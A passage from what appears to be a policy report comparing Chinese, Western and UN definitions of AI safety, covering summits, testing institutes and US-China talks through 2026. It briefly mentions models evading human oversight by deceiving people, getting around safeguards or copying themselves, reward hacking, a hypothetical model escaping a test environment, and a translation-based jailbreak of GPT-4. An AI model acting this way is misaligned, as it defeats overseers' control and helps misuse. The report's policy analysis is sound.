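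China has been slow to turn this guidance into law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC keeps its influence through TC260's annual updates instead of hurrying to issue more binding rules. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that a revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, and that new guidelines for AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly.

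In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI described two expert drafts of a national AI law with provisions on frontier safety and special requirements for AI systems above a certain size. The government had announced plans for such a law in 2023, and experts were still producing drafts in October 2026.

Views within China also differ on how pressing loss of control is. The think tank CAICT gave it "medium-low priority" in a report that Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises. CAICT rated its severity as very high but thought it unlikely in the near term, and recommended long-term monitoring. It ranked leaks from industry chatbots higher because they are likely, even though they do less damage.

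### The minister's six risks

On 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 published version 3.0, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, set out a rather different list in the CAC's magazine. A Chinese financial site reproduced the passage in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). Chen's six risks, in order, are:

1. **Political security.** Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up conflict.
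2. **Cyberattacks.** AI finds software flaws and writes malicious code faster. Chen cites two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of this.
3. **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign agencies collect data with AI, and Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign AI products.
4. **Technological monopoly.** Some countries use export controls, blacklists and closed systems to hold others back.
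5. **Social governance.** Opaque or biased algorithms, misuse of personal data and unclear responsibility are outrunning the law.
6. **War.** AI increasingly determines how well an army can find and hit its targets, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

Chen wrote that the first of these directly threatens China's "political, institutional and ideological security", as translated in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). None of the six passages mentions AI that escapes human control or helps someone make a biological weapon. Chen's remedies include a national platform to monitor AI risks, stronger security reviews, laws on AI research and use, and more work on Chinese chips and software.

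Chen runs an intelligence service, and a British or American counterpart would also worry about hackers, spies and foreign propaganda. The order probably reflects the ministry's job more than the government's view of every AI risk. But few Western intelligence chiefs would describe a threat to the governing party's ideology as a threat to the country.

The fourth risk is a direct conflict with Washington. Every version of the framework from 2024 onwards that lists supply-chain risks contains the same complaint, that "certain countries" use export controls to cut off chips, software and tools. American officials defend limits on chip exports as protecting national security. The same control can therefore be a security measure in Washington and an *anquan* risk in Beijing, and better translation will not resolve that disagreement. China does not reject export controls on principle. By the end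 of October 2026 it had introduced its own controls on AI exports, which are the subject of a brief in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

### How analysts read the texts

Colville thinks that Western researchers read too much of their own concerns into Chinese documents. In Colville's view, the Chinese state's idea of AI safety puts political control first and is in important ways unsafe by the standards of freer societies. The evidence includes sample test questions, partly written by an organisation that helped draft the chatbot standard. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and negative foreign opinion of China as a possible threat to national security.

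Colville also tested three Chinese models by asking, in English, for exchange programmes that help preserve Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek listed none and instead produced text praising the government's efforts. Alibaba's Qwen3 listed some, along with government-sponsored ones.

The experiment was small, with only a few questions put to three models, but its results match the written rules. It is harder to tell whether this political purpose leaves room for others. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI safety, and the Carnegie Endowment's Scott Singer saw in it a strong similarity to thinking abroad about catastrophic risks. Colville objects that ten of the 17 had contributed to the chatbot standard, so they probably understood "safety" in the standard's sense. This shows that the companies accept political censorship, as they must to operate in China,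 but not that they are insincere about weapons or loss of control, because a company can both censor a model and test it for dangerous abilities.

Other analysts have seen the meaning of *anquan* expand. An expert interviewed by the China Media Project in 2024 pointed to a decision by the Communist Party's Central Committee that July, which called for a system to supervise AI *anquan* in a passage on public safety. The expert believed this was the first time such a senior document had referred to AI safety in the sense of public safety rather than control of content. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, also saw AI safety becoming a higher priority for Beijing, though still tied to geopolitical competition and the desire for technological progress.

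Concordia AI's 2026 briefs document actual safety work by Chinese developers, including a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, ByteDance's new safety department, and DeepSeek's efforts against reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating. They also report that in September 2026 the regulator warned about loss of control and about AI's use in biology. Concordia AI promotes cooperation on frontier safety, which gives it a reason to look for good news, but it also publishes unfavorable findings. In May 2026 it found that safety against loss of control had stagnated, though safeguards against misuse were improving.

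Concern about frontier risks also has an institutional base in the China AI Safety and Development Association, which opened in February 2025 as the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad. It is a network of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks, and it lacks the large testing staff of the British institute. So far it has mainly represented China in international discussions. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call its creation a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI, but expect domestic obstacles and geopolitical tension to shape what it can do. Its members may influence policy through their standing and advice, but the association cannot order a company to hold back a model.

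In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) sees a Chinese debate between control and speed that differs from the American one. Lee notes that when American AI leaders called for a slower pace in September 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". That same month, Xi said in Washington that AI must stay under human control. The two positions are compatible if officials believe they can control AI without slowing it down, and CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

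Like *anquan*, the word "control" is easy to misread. In Chinese technology policy, "controllable" often means that foreigners cannot cut off the supply. Concordia AI interpreted the slogan about safe, reliable and controllable technology, repeated in an essay on national security, as a sign of concern about loss of control. That is possible, but the slogan alone is weak evidence for it. "Control" may also mean control of the public. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the quietness of the debate to control rather than consent, so the absence of loud public fears is a poor guide to what people think.

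Much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give different documents. Colville relies mainly on rules that companies must satisfy before they can launch a chatbot, while Carnegie and Concordia AI give more weight to guidance, research and speeches. The rules the state enforced in late 2026 were still mostly about content, including politics, discrimination, privacy and accuracy. The guidance, though, has moved steadily towards frontier risks for two years. If the CAC started refusing to register models that helped with weapons or deceived evaluators in tests, Colville's reading would become much harder to defend.

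### Where the meanings overlap

The table compares the Chinese texts with the American, British and EU definitions.

| Harm | Where China covers it | Western counterpart | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Framework; Chen's second risk | EU code, Order 14409, SB 53, Britain's institute | Strong |
| Help with biological and other weapons | Framework since 2024 | EU code, SB 53, Britain's institute | Strong in policy texts, but absent from the 31 risks in China's chatbot test |
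| Loss of control | Framework since 2024, as a principle since 2025 | EU code, SB 53, Britain's institute | Strong, though *shikong* is broader |
| Discrimination and misuse of personal data | 2023 measures, chatbot test, framework | EU AI Act and privacy law | Partial |
| Threats to political order | 2023 measures, chatbot test, Chen's first risk | EU code on harmful manipulation | Weak |
| Foreign limits on technology | Framework; Chen's fourth risk | None; Washington uses such limits as protection | Opposed |

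Cyberattacks may be the easiest subject for cooperation, because China's intelligence minister, its standards committee and the Trump administration all worry about them. But each government also wants to keep its own offensive abilities secret, so they may not share tests even if they agree on the danger.

The EU and China could agree on part of what counts as harmful political manipulation. Both would object to a foreign agency running thousands of fake accounts that impersonate local citizens. They disagree about whether accurate criticism of the government is harmful, much as Western governments and China did in the UN talks on information security.

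## AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi, 2023 to February 2026

China, the United States, Britain and the EU first endorsed a common text on AI safety in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Governments met again in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. From the first summit to the fourth, the number of governments and organisations endorsing the main text roughly tripled. Severe risks such as AI-assisted weapons and loss of control, which had prompted the first summit, were no longer in the main text by the fourth.

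| Summit | What the text treats as safety | Main promise | Who endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Misuse and loss of control of frontier AI, plus everyday harms such as bias | Study the risks together and write national policies | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | All AI risks, with two severe ones described in detail | Proposals for risk thresholds before the Paris summit | 27 countries and the EU, without China |
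| Paris, February 2025 | "Trust and Safety", with one named risk, to information integrity | Wider access, and monitoring of AI's effects on energy and jobs | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, without the US and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nothing under that name; a section on "Secure and Trusted AI" | Voluntary platforms and guides | 88 countries and organisations at first, including the US, Britain, China and Russia |

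### Bletchley's two kinds of risk

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the signatories called it urgent to address problems that AI already causes in areas such as housing, employment and health, including bias and threats to privacy and fairness. They singled out frontier AI, which people might deliberately misuse or fail to control, and warned that it could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

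The declaration's plan of action covers only the frontier risks, so the signatories' "operative concept" of safety, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini call it, was narrower than the one they published.

The Bletchley Declaration required little of its signatories. Governments would identify risks of shared concern, build a common scientific understanding of them, and write their own policies, which could differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". China could therefore sign and keep its rules on chatbot content, while the EU finished a law on product safety and rights. James and Suleiman (2023), in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, presented the declaration as a boost to global cooperation on AI safety. It did help cooperation, mainly by bringing the United States and China into the same process.

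### Seoul's plan for risk thresholds

South Korea and Britain, the co-chairs in Seoul, widened the theme. On 21 May 2024 the leaders of ten countries and the EU declared that safety, innovation and inclusivity were "inter-related goals", according to the English text from Japan's Foreign Ministry. The next day ministers from a larger group adopted a longer statement, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), available in full from The World and Japan Database. China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join their agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

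The ministers said a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of a model that was able or inclined to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting around its safeguards or copying itself without permission. No other summit text describes severe harm as precisely. China's standards committee covered weapons and loss of control in its own framework four months later, so this list probably isn't what kept China out.

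The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risk would be severe without appropriate safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They would do this "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

At the Seoul summit, governments aimed to produce a set of proposals by February 2025 but did not commit to doing so. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, made the plan sound firmer, saying that countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Computer Weekly went further with the headline *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*.

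Even proposals would have taken work, because the Seoul wording leaves open the hardest choice, which is how much a model must help before the risk counts as severe. Suppose 5% of untrained volunteers can complete a harmless stand-in for a weapons task with the internet alone, and 15% can with a model's help. The model has tripled the success rate, but 85% of the volunteers who use it still fail. Ministers who agree that a model must not "meaningfully assist" weapon makers could still disagree about whether this one does. To settle it, they would have to choose the task, the kind of volunteer and the increase in success rate that counts as severe.

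Sixteen AI developers, including China's Zhipu AI, made a similar promise in Seoul. They signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish their own thresholds for severe risks by the Paris summit. Several did so, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks only days before the summit began.

### What became of the thresholds

Governments did not deliver their thresholds. The version of the Paris statement on the Canadian Prime Minister's website contains no threshold and no proposal for one. Its signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits but only "note" the voluntary commitments launched there, a verb diplomats use to record something without endorsing it. They promise to keep addressing risks to information integrity, roughly the reliability of what people read and hear, but do not mention weapons or loss of control.

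Of the 27 countries that planned the thresholds in Seoul, 21 signed the Paris statement. Britain, the United States, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey did not.

In November 2024, government testing institutes moved slightly closer to agreement by issuing a joint statement on how to assess AI risks. The statement, announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *FACT SHEET*, did not set a level at which risks become severe.

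Governments instead set thresholds separately, and those thresholds differ. The EU gave final approval to its AI Act the day before the ministers in Seoul made their plan. Korea, the host of that summit, later set a compute threshold ten times as high as the EU's.

Differing definitions probably did not cause this failure. The 27 governments had already agreed on which risks worried them, and there is no sign that any of them objected to the meaning of "severe". But the statement did not assign the work to a particular body, so progress depended on the next host and on governments staying interested. France, the next host, preferred a summit about public benefits, and a new American administration took office three weeks before the summit opened.

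### Why the United States and Britain did not sign in Paris

The US government declined to explain its refusal, according to the Law Gazette. In *Remarks*, US Vice President JD Vance (2025) told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

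In his speech, Vance accepted that governments should protect children from predators online but objected to stopping adults from reading opinions that officials consider misinformation. The statement that the United States refused to sign named only one risk, information integrity, so this objection may have been one reason for the refusal. The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK's stance on 'opportunity and security'* (2025) mentioned another possible reason, citing reports that Washington had questioned the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI".

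A spokesperson explained Britain's refusal to sign by saying that the government agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Five months later a minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), gave a member of the House of Lords the same two reasons in almost the same words.

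Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. His complaint is fair, because Britain mostly objected to what the statement left out. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington.

The United States fails the first part of the three-part test, because the public record contains only a speech and some press reports, not a stated objection to the meaning of a term. Britain comes closer. It wanted the statement to cover national security, and three days later it replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name. But it complained about the statement's coverage and clarity, not about the meaning of "safety" or any other word in it.

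Neither refusal meets the second condition, which requires that a different definition would have changed what somebody had to do. The Paris statement did not oblige any government to test a model, report an incident or pass a law, so redefining safety to include every threat to national security would not have changed the signatories' duties.

The third condition concerns whether these governments would have signed once the wording was settled. Both had a chance to consider another text a year later in New Delhi.

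### New Delhi and the missing word

*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes the February 2026 summit as the first in the series to be held in the Global South. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Indian embassy in Belgrade, covers access to AI, economic growth, security and trust, science, social empowerment, skills and energy efficiency. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not use "safety" or "risk".

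The section on "Secure and Trusted AI" recognises the importance of security in AI systems and of voluntary measures led by industry. Its only concrete product is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and advice for voluntary use. A draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February as *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) has almost identical wording, so governments had settled nearly all of the text before the summit.

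The list of endorsers soon grew from 88 to 91, as IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported. The United States and Britain were both on the list.

The United States signed the New Delhi declaration, but wording may not have been the only obstacle to its signing in Paris, because the substance had changed too. The New Delhi text contains neither "sustainable" nor "inclusive", the words that Washington had reportedly questioned, although it still calls for wider access and energy-efficient AI. It also doesn't mention a UN dialogue on AI governance, which governments in Paris had reaffirmed their commitment to start.

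In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, the head of the American delegation said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios 2026). Kratsios complained that the UN dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". He welcomed the change in the summits' titles from "safety" to "action" to "impact", but wondered whether it was much more than cosmetic. An administration that rejects global governance on principle would probably have refused the Paris statement even with a better definition of safety, so its refusal most likely fails the third condition as well.

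Britain's signature on the New Delhi declaration is harder to reconcile with its stated reasons for refusing the Paris statement in 2025. It had objected that the Paris statement offered too little clarity on global governance and said too little about national security. By that reasoning it should also have refused the New Delhi declaration, which mentions neither subject. Britain may have preferred to side with Washington both times, as its critics suspected, or it may have seen no point in quarrelling with India over a text that committed nobody to anything. Either explanation would mean that the wording Britain complained about in Paris did not decide whether it signed.

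### Access, inclusion and local languages

Developing countries had been asking for a broader agenda since the first summit, at Bletchley, where participants included Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. Governments there recognised the need to close the "digital divide" and help poorer countries build AI capacity. Inclusivity became one of the three themes in Seoul. India co-hosted the Paris summit, then organised the New Delhi summit around development and access. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) contrasted this focus with the earlier emphasis on frontier risks and safety guardrails.

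The case for access starts with reliable digital infrastructure and affordable connectivity, which the New Delhi declaration calls prerequisites for using AI. A farmer without them gets no benefit from an AI model, however safe it is. A government whose companies and universities cannot afford advanced AI also has little expertise to judge its safety, and has to rely on the assessments of others.

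The second argument is about who sets the agenda. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change told NBC News that it was good for the world if people did not see AI only as a race between the United States and China (*India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*). He thought India was rejecting that idea most confidently.

The strongest part of the case concerns local languages, because they are a safety issue even under a narrow definition of AI safety. Developers train and test their safeguards mostly in a few widely used languages. In 2023 researchers at Brown University got past GPT-4's safeguards by translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu. A model can therefore pass a safety test in English but still help a criminal who writes in another language. The ministers in Seoul accepted this point when they asked for testing methods that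 account for cultural and linguistic diversity.

Access fits the definition of AI safety less well, because a clinic that cannot afford any AI system has missed a benefit, not been harmed by AI. Governments may reasonably consider lack of access more urgent than the harm AI does. But if they call access safety, they can claim progress on AI safety without testing any models.

Critics of the broader agenda reply that it displaced work on severe risks. A summit lasts a few days, and officials who spend months negotiating about skills and energy have less time for biological weapons. By the end of the Paris meeting, the series was already "becoming less and less about safety", according to the presenter of an NPR report by Shivaram (2025), *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*. Companies' promises also moved away from safety, from thresholds for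 severe risks in Seoul to two voluntary pledges in New Delhi to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages, as reported in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026).

The timing supports the critics, but the Seoul statement is good evidence against them. It includes a full section on inclusivity, the most precise account of severe risk in the series, and the plan for thresholds. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda endorsed all of it. A broad agenda therefore did not require leaving out severe risks, although it made them easier to leave out later.

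American policy probably did more than developing countries' priorities to shift the summits' focus from risks to benefits. Lawfare found the same shift at the G7 in 2025, where developing countries do not set the agenda. It attributed the shift mainly to the Trump administration's influence, followed by geopolitical competition, industry pressure and AI's record of success.

In New Delhi, Kratsios used the access argument against safety policy, saying that a focus on "speculative risks" isolates developing countries from the AI economy. He then offered those countries financing and technical volunteers to help them adopt American AI. He also dismissed equity as an ideological obsession, so he meant something different by access than his hosts did. India wanted affordable resources that countries could share and adapt, while the United States wanted to sell American AI.

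### The network of AI safety institutes

Technical work on safety continued outside the summit declarations. Britain and the United States had announced the first government AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and in Seoul ten countries and the EU agreed to link these institutes. Germany and Italy signed that agreement but were not among the members when the network began work, while Kenya was, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

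The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They met in San Francisco in November 2024 and adopted a mission statement as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). Their institutes would help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to minimise harm. The statement gave them four priorities:

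- **Research** on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, with members sharing the most relevant results.
- **Testing**, including common methods and joint exercises.
- **Guidance**, such as shared approaches to interpreting test results.
- **Inclusion** of countries in all regions and at all levels of development.

The members did not define AI safety, and each priority contains the phrase "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so every institute could follow its own government's definition. Still, if the members had pursued the third priority far enough, the network could have taken over the work on thresholds, because a threshold is a shared interpretation of a test result.

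In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took on the new role of coordinator, and the ten members stayed the same. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, said the new name reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It mentioned trust, adoption, jobs and growth, but used the word "safety" only in the group's old name. The British and American institutes had already dropped the word from their own names, and *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) treated the change as part of a trend.

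Some of the network's later work would have suited either its old name or its new one. Before the New Delhi summit, members listed eight points of agreement, which Britain's AI Security Institute summarised in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them, report uncertainty, and check the results for errors. They also agreed that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, which had been the developing countries' best argument before the name changed.

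The network's members left open whether evaluations should use "risk models", which explain how the thing a test measures could lead to real-world harm. Suppose an AI model finds 40% of the flaws that testers have planted in a program. A risk model would cover who might use this ability, which systems they could attack and how quickly defenders could repair them. Without it, a government cannot judge from the score how worried to be. The network's stated purpose in 2024 was to understand and reduce risks, but a little over a year later its members could not agree that every evaluation needs a risk model, partly because some tests, such as public benchmarks, do not measure risk at all.

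In July 2026 the network, which now uses the initials NAAIMES, completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026), on automated evaluation of large language models. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains that in such tests software, often another language model, scores each answer without direct human judgement. Australia contributed through its AI Safety Institute, which has kept "Safety" in its name.

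The guidance covers how outside evaluators should choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's full ability and keep proper records, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Differences in these practices are usually what stops one institute from using another's results. For example, two testers may get different scores for the same model only because they gave it different amounts of computing time. The summary does not specify a score that should cause alarm. The network's joint tests, which began before the renaming, are separate from this guidance.

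### Retreat or survival?

The renaming can be read as a retreat from safety. The members replaced a purpose, preventing harm, with an activity, measurement, which can help companies sell AI as well as help regulators oversee it. The announcement's emphasis on adoption and the open question about risk models both support this reading.

Others think a technical focus let cooperation survive. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* interprets the change as a long-term emphasis on rigorous, comparable evaluation of capabilities and risks. GMF's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* lists continued American membership among the policies that still connect the Trump administration to its allies on AI safety. The United States is also an active member. NIST, the US standards agency, published the members' points of agreement, and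 the 2026 guidance builds on a NIST document.

The second reading explains more of what the network has done since, though nobody can show that the network needed a new name. The United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name in June 2025, then stayed in the network for about six months before the network changed its name. Members kept working on dangerous AI abilities. Alongside the 2026 guidance, Canada's institute published a case for openness in testing that excluded details that could help people misuse AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

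But the cooperation that survived is narrower than what governments planned in Seoul. The network's ten members define safety differently, but they can agree on how to run a test because each remains free to decide what the result means. The network's next guidance will pay particular attention to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Good tests of agents could help measure whether a model evades human oversight, one of the two severe risks the ministers named in 2024. Governments would still have to decide how much evasion is unacceptable.

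## The UN dialogue and the US-China talks, 2024 to November 2026

All 193 UN member states have a seat in the General Assembly, whereas only invited governments took part in the AI summits and the network of testing institutes has ten members. Since 2024, member states have agreed on a phrase for the kind of AI they want and held a first global dialogue, but they have set no limits on frontier models. The United States and China have also negotiated directly, and in September 2026 they agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. They did not publish a definition of an incident, and they used different names for the technology.

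### Two resolutions in 2024

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, a US draft on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, on 21 March 2024. Unlike the summit declarations, the resolution defines that phrase. It means non-military systems that are human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive and responsible, and that respect human rights and international law, protect privacy and serve sustainable development. The resolution also calls on everyone to stop using systems that cannot be operated in line with human rights law.

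China drafted the second resolution, on international cooperation to build AI capacity, and the Assembly adopted it on 1 July 2024. In it, governments asked richer countries to help poorer ones obtain the infrastructure and skills to use AI. They also called for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment, which suits China because its companies cannot buy the best American chips.

Both resolutions passed without a vote, and the United States and China each co-sponsored the other's. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so neither government had to give anything up. A government could also easily support both, because the American text covered the qualities an AI system should have and the Chinese text covered who has access to AI.

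The American definition would be hard to use in a test, because someone would first have to decide whose ethics apply and how ethical a model must be. California's law and the EU's code name particular harms, such as help with biological weapons, that a laboratory can design an experiment to look for. The American definition also leaves out military systems, the uses of AI on which the United States and China were least likely to agree.

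### What governments wanted from the Geneva dialogue

The General Assembly later set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

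Organisations and individuals sent in more than 1,500 written submissions during six months of consultations before the session. Governments, companies, universities, technical experts and civil society took part. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN agency for digital technologies, reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most of the other groups ranked safety first.

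One reason for the split is that most UN members are developing countries with no frontier AI companies to regulate, so a count of governments will favour capacity even if every country that builds frontier models puts safety first. A government can also want capacity for the sake of safety, since it needs its own engineers and computers to check a foreign model. The rankings do not show what people meant by each theme. A company that ranked safety first may have been thinking of cyberattacks, while a charity may have been thinking of children's use of chatbots.

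The speeches in Geneva had a similar range. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an American statement about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. The White House sent an adviser to deliver it and took part only at working level. The European Commission's representative asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

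The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary of the discussions afterwards. CADE lists its recurring themes as bridging divides between countries, building capacity and infrastructure, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating internationally. The list does not include tests of dangerous models or interoperable rules. Protecting children is the theme that comes closest to a specific harm.

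Harm to children may be the easiest AI harm for governments to agree on. In Geneva, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a pledge on AI and child safety. Tanner and colleagues note that three weeks earlier, G7 leaders had called for age-appropriate chatbots and coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Britain and the EU already act against such material, though for different reasons.

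A proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives without creating a global regulator, gave more attention to interoperability. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that Costa Rica suggested "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House thinks governments could achieve this with shared terminology, comparable risk classifications, consistent documentation, incident reports usable across borders, and methods for testing models in many languages.

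Chatham House considers these steps technical and not overtly political, so governments could take them even while tensions rise. That seems right for documentation and multilingual testing, but less convincing for risk classifications, because somebody has to decide whether to include political unrest as a category. Chatham House also accepts that the UN process cannot bind the United States or China, and expects it to work best among other countries.

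The second session will be in New York in May 2027. Participants at a meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues pointed out that the dialogue has no mandate to meet again after that. Some found the Geneva discussion abstract, though several saw it as the first real chance for developing countries to shape AI governance.

### Guterres's one-year deadline

On 23 November 2026, at the close of a Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados, Guterres urged UN members to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by credible and independent oversight. He said countries needed a shared understanding of emerging risks and independent ways to evaluate powerful systems (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express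 Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. A definition of an AI incident based on harm leaves out near misses, such as when a model breaks out of a test environment and engineers shut it down before it does any damage. Other developers would then learn nothing from the event.

He was more specific at the Security Council the next day. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common baselines for frontier AI, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and safeguards to match those risks. He also wanted to hold AI companies accountable, as governments do with companies in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy.

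A common baseline for frontier AI is similar to the risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul hoped to propose within nine months but never did. Guterres has asked 193 governments to finish a whole framework in twelve months. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to do most of the work of persuading them.

The General Assembly could adopt a framework by majority vote, as it did with the resolutions on autonomous weapons, but a vote would not get the countries that have the technology to join. The UN's scientific panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Two months before Guterres spoke, Trump had told the Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

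The summit in Barbados was also about access, despite its title. The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants asked for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control and for shared regional pools of AI processors. Their final text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, Xinhua reported. "AI safety" in Bridgetown therefore included access to AI, which governments in the Geneva consultations had ranked ahead of safety.

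### The Shanghai organisation and the Paris Call

Two smaller groups formed in 2026 around different ideas of safety. China's premier had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. No major Western democracy signed, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). China presented the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI and keep a few American companies from dominating it.

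For its supporters, safety includes human control of AI, protection against its abuse by terrorists and criminals, and limits on what others may do in the name of safety. In September, Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg took this as criticism of American limits on chip exports, or of rules that would favour a few top models over open-source ones.

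The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has a narrower subject. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents. In practice, this treats safety as finding dangerous faults in AI systems and warning others about them. The signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and "where appropriate" lets each of them decide when a test is necessary.

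The United States belongs to neither group. It has its own groupings, including the 34 other countries with which it issued a joint statement on AI opportunity in June. Tanner and colleagues describe that statement as a pro-growth approach to AI.

### Two years without official talks

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. They issued no joint statement.

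In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. It was short and left little to dispute, partly because neither side wanted a machine to make that decision.

The two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks on AI, which Xiao (2026) calls remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, but they signed nothing on AI. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, adds that American chips licensed for sale to China were still not reaching the country in September.

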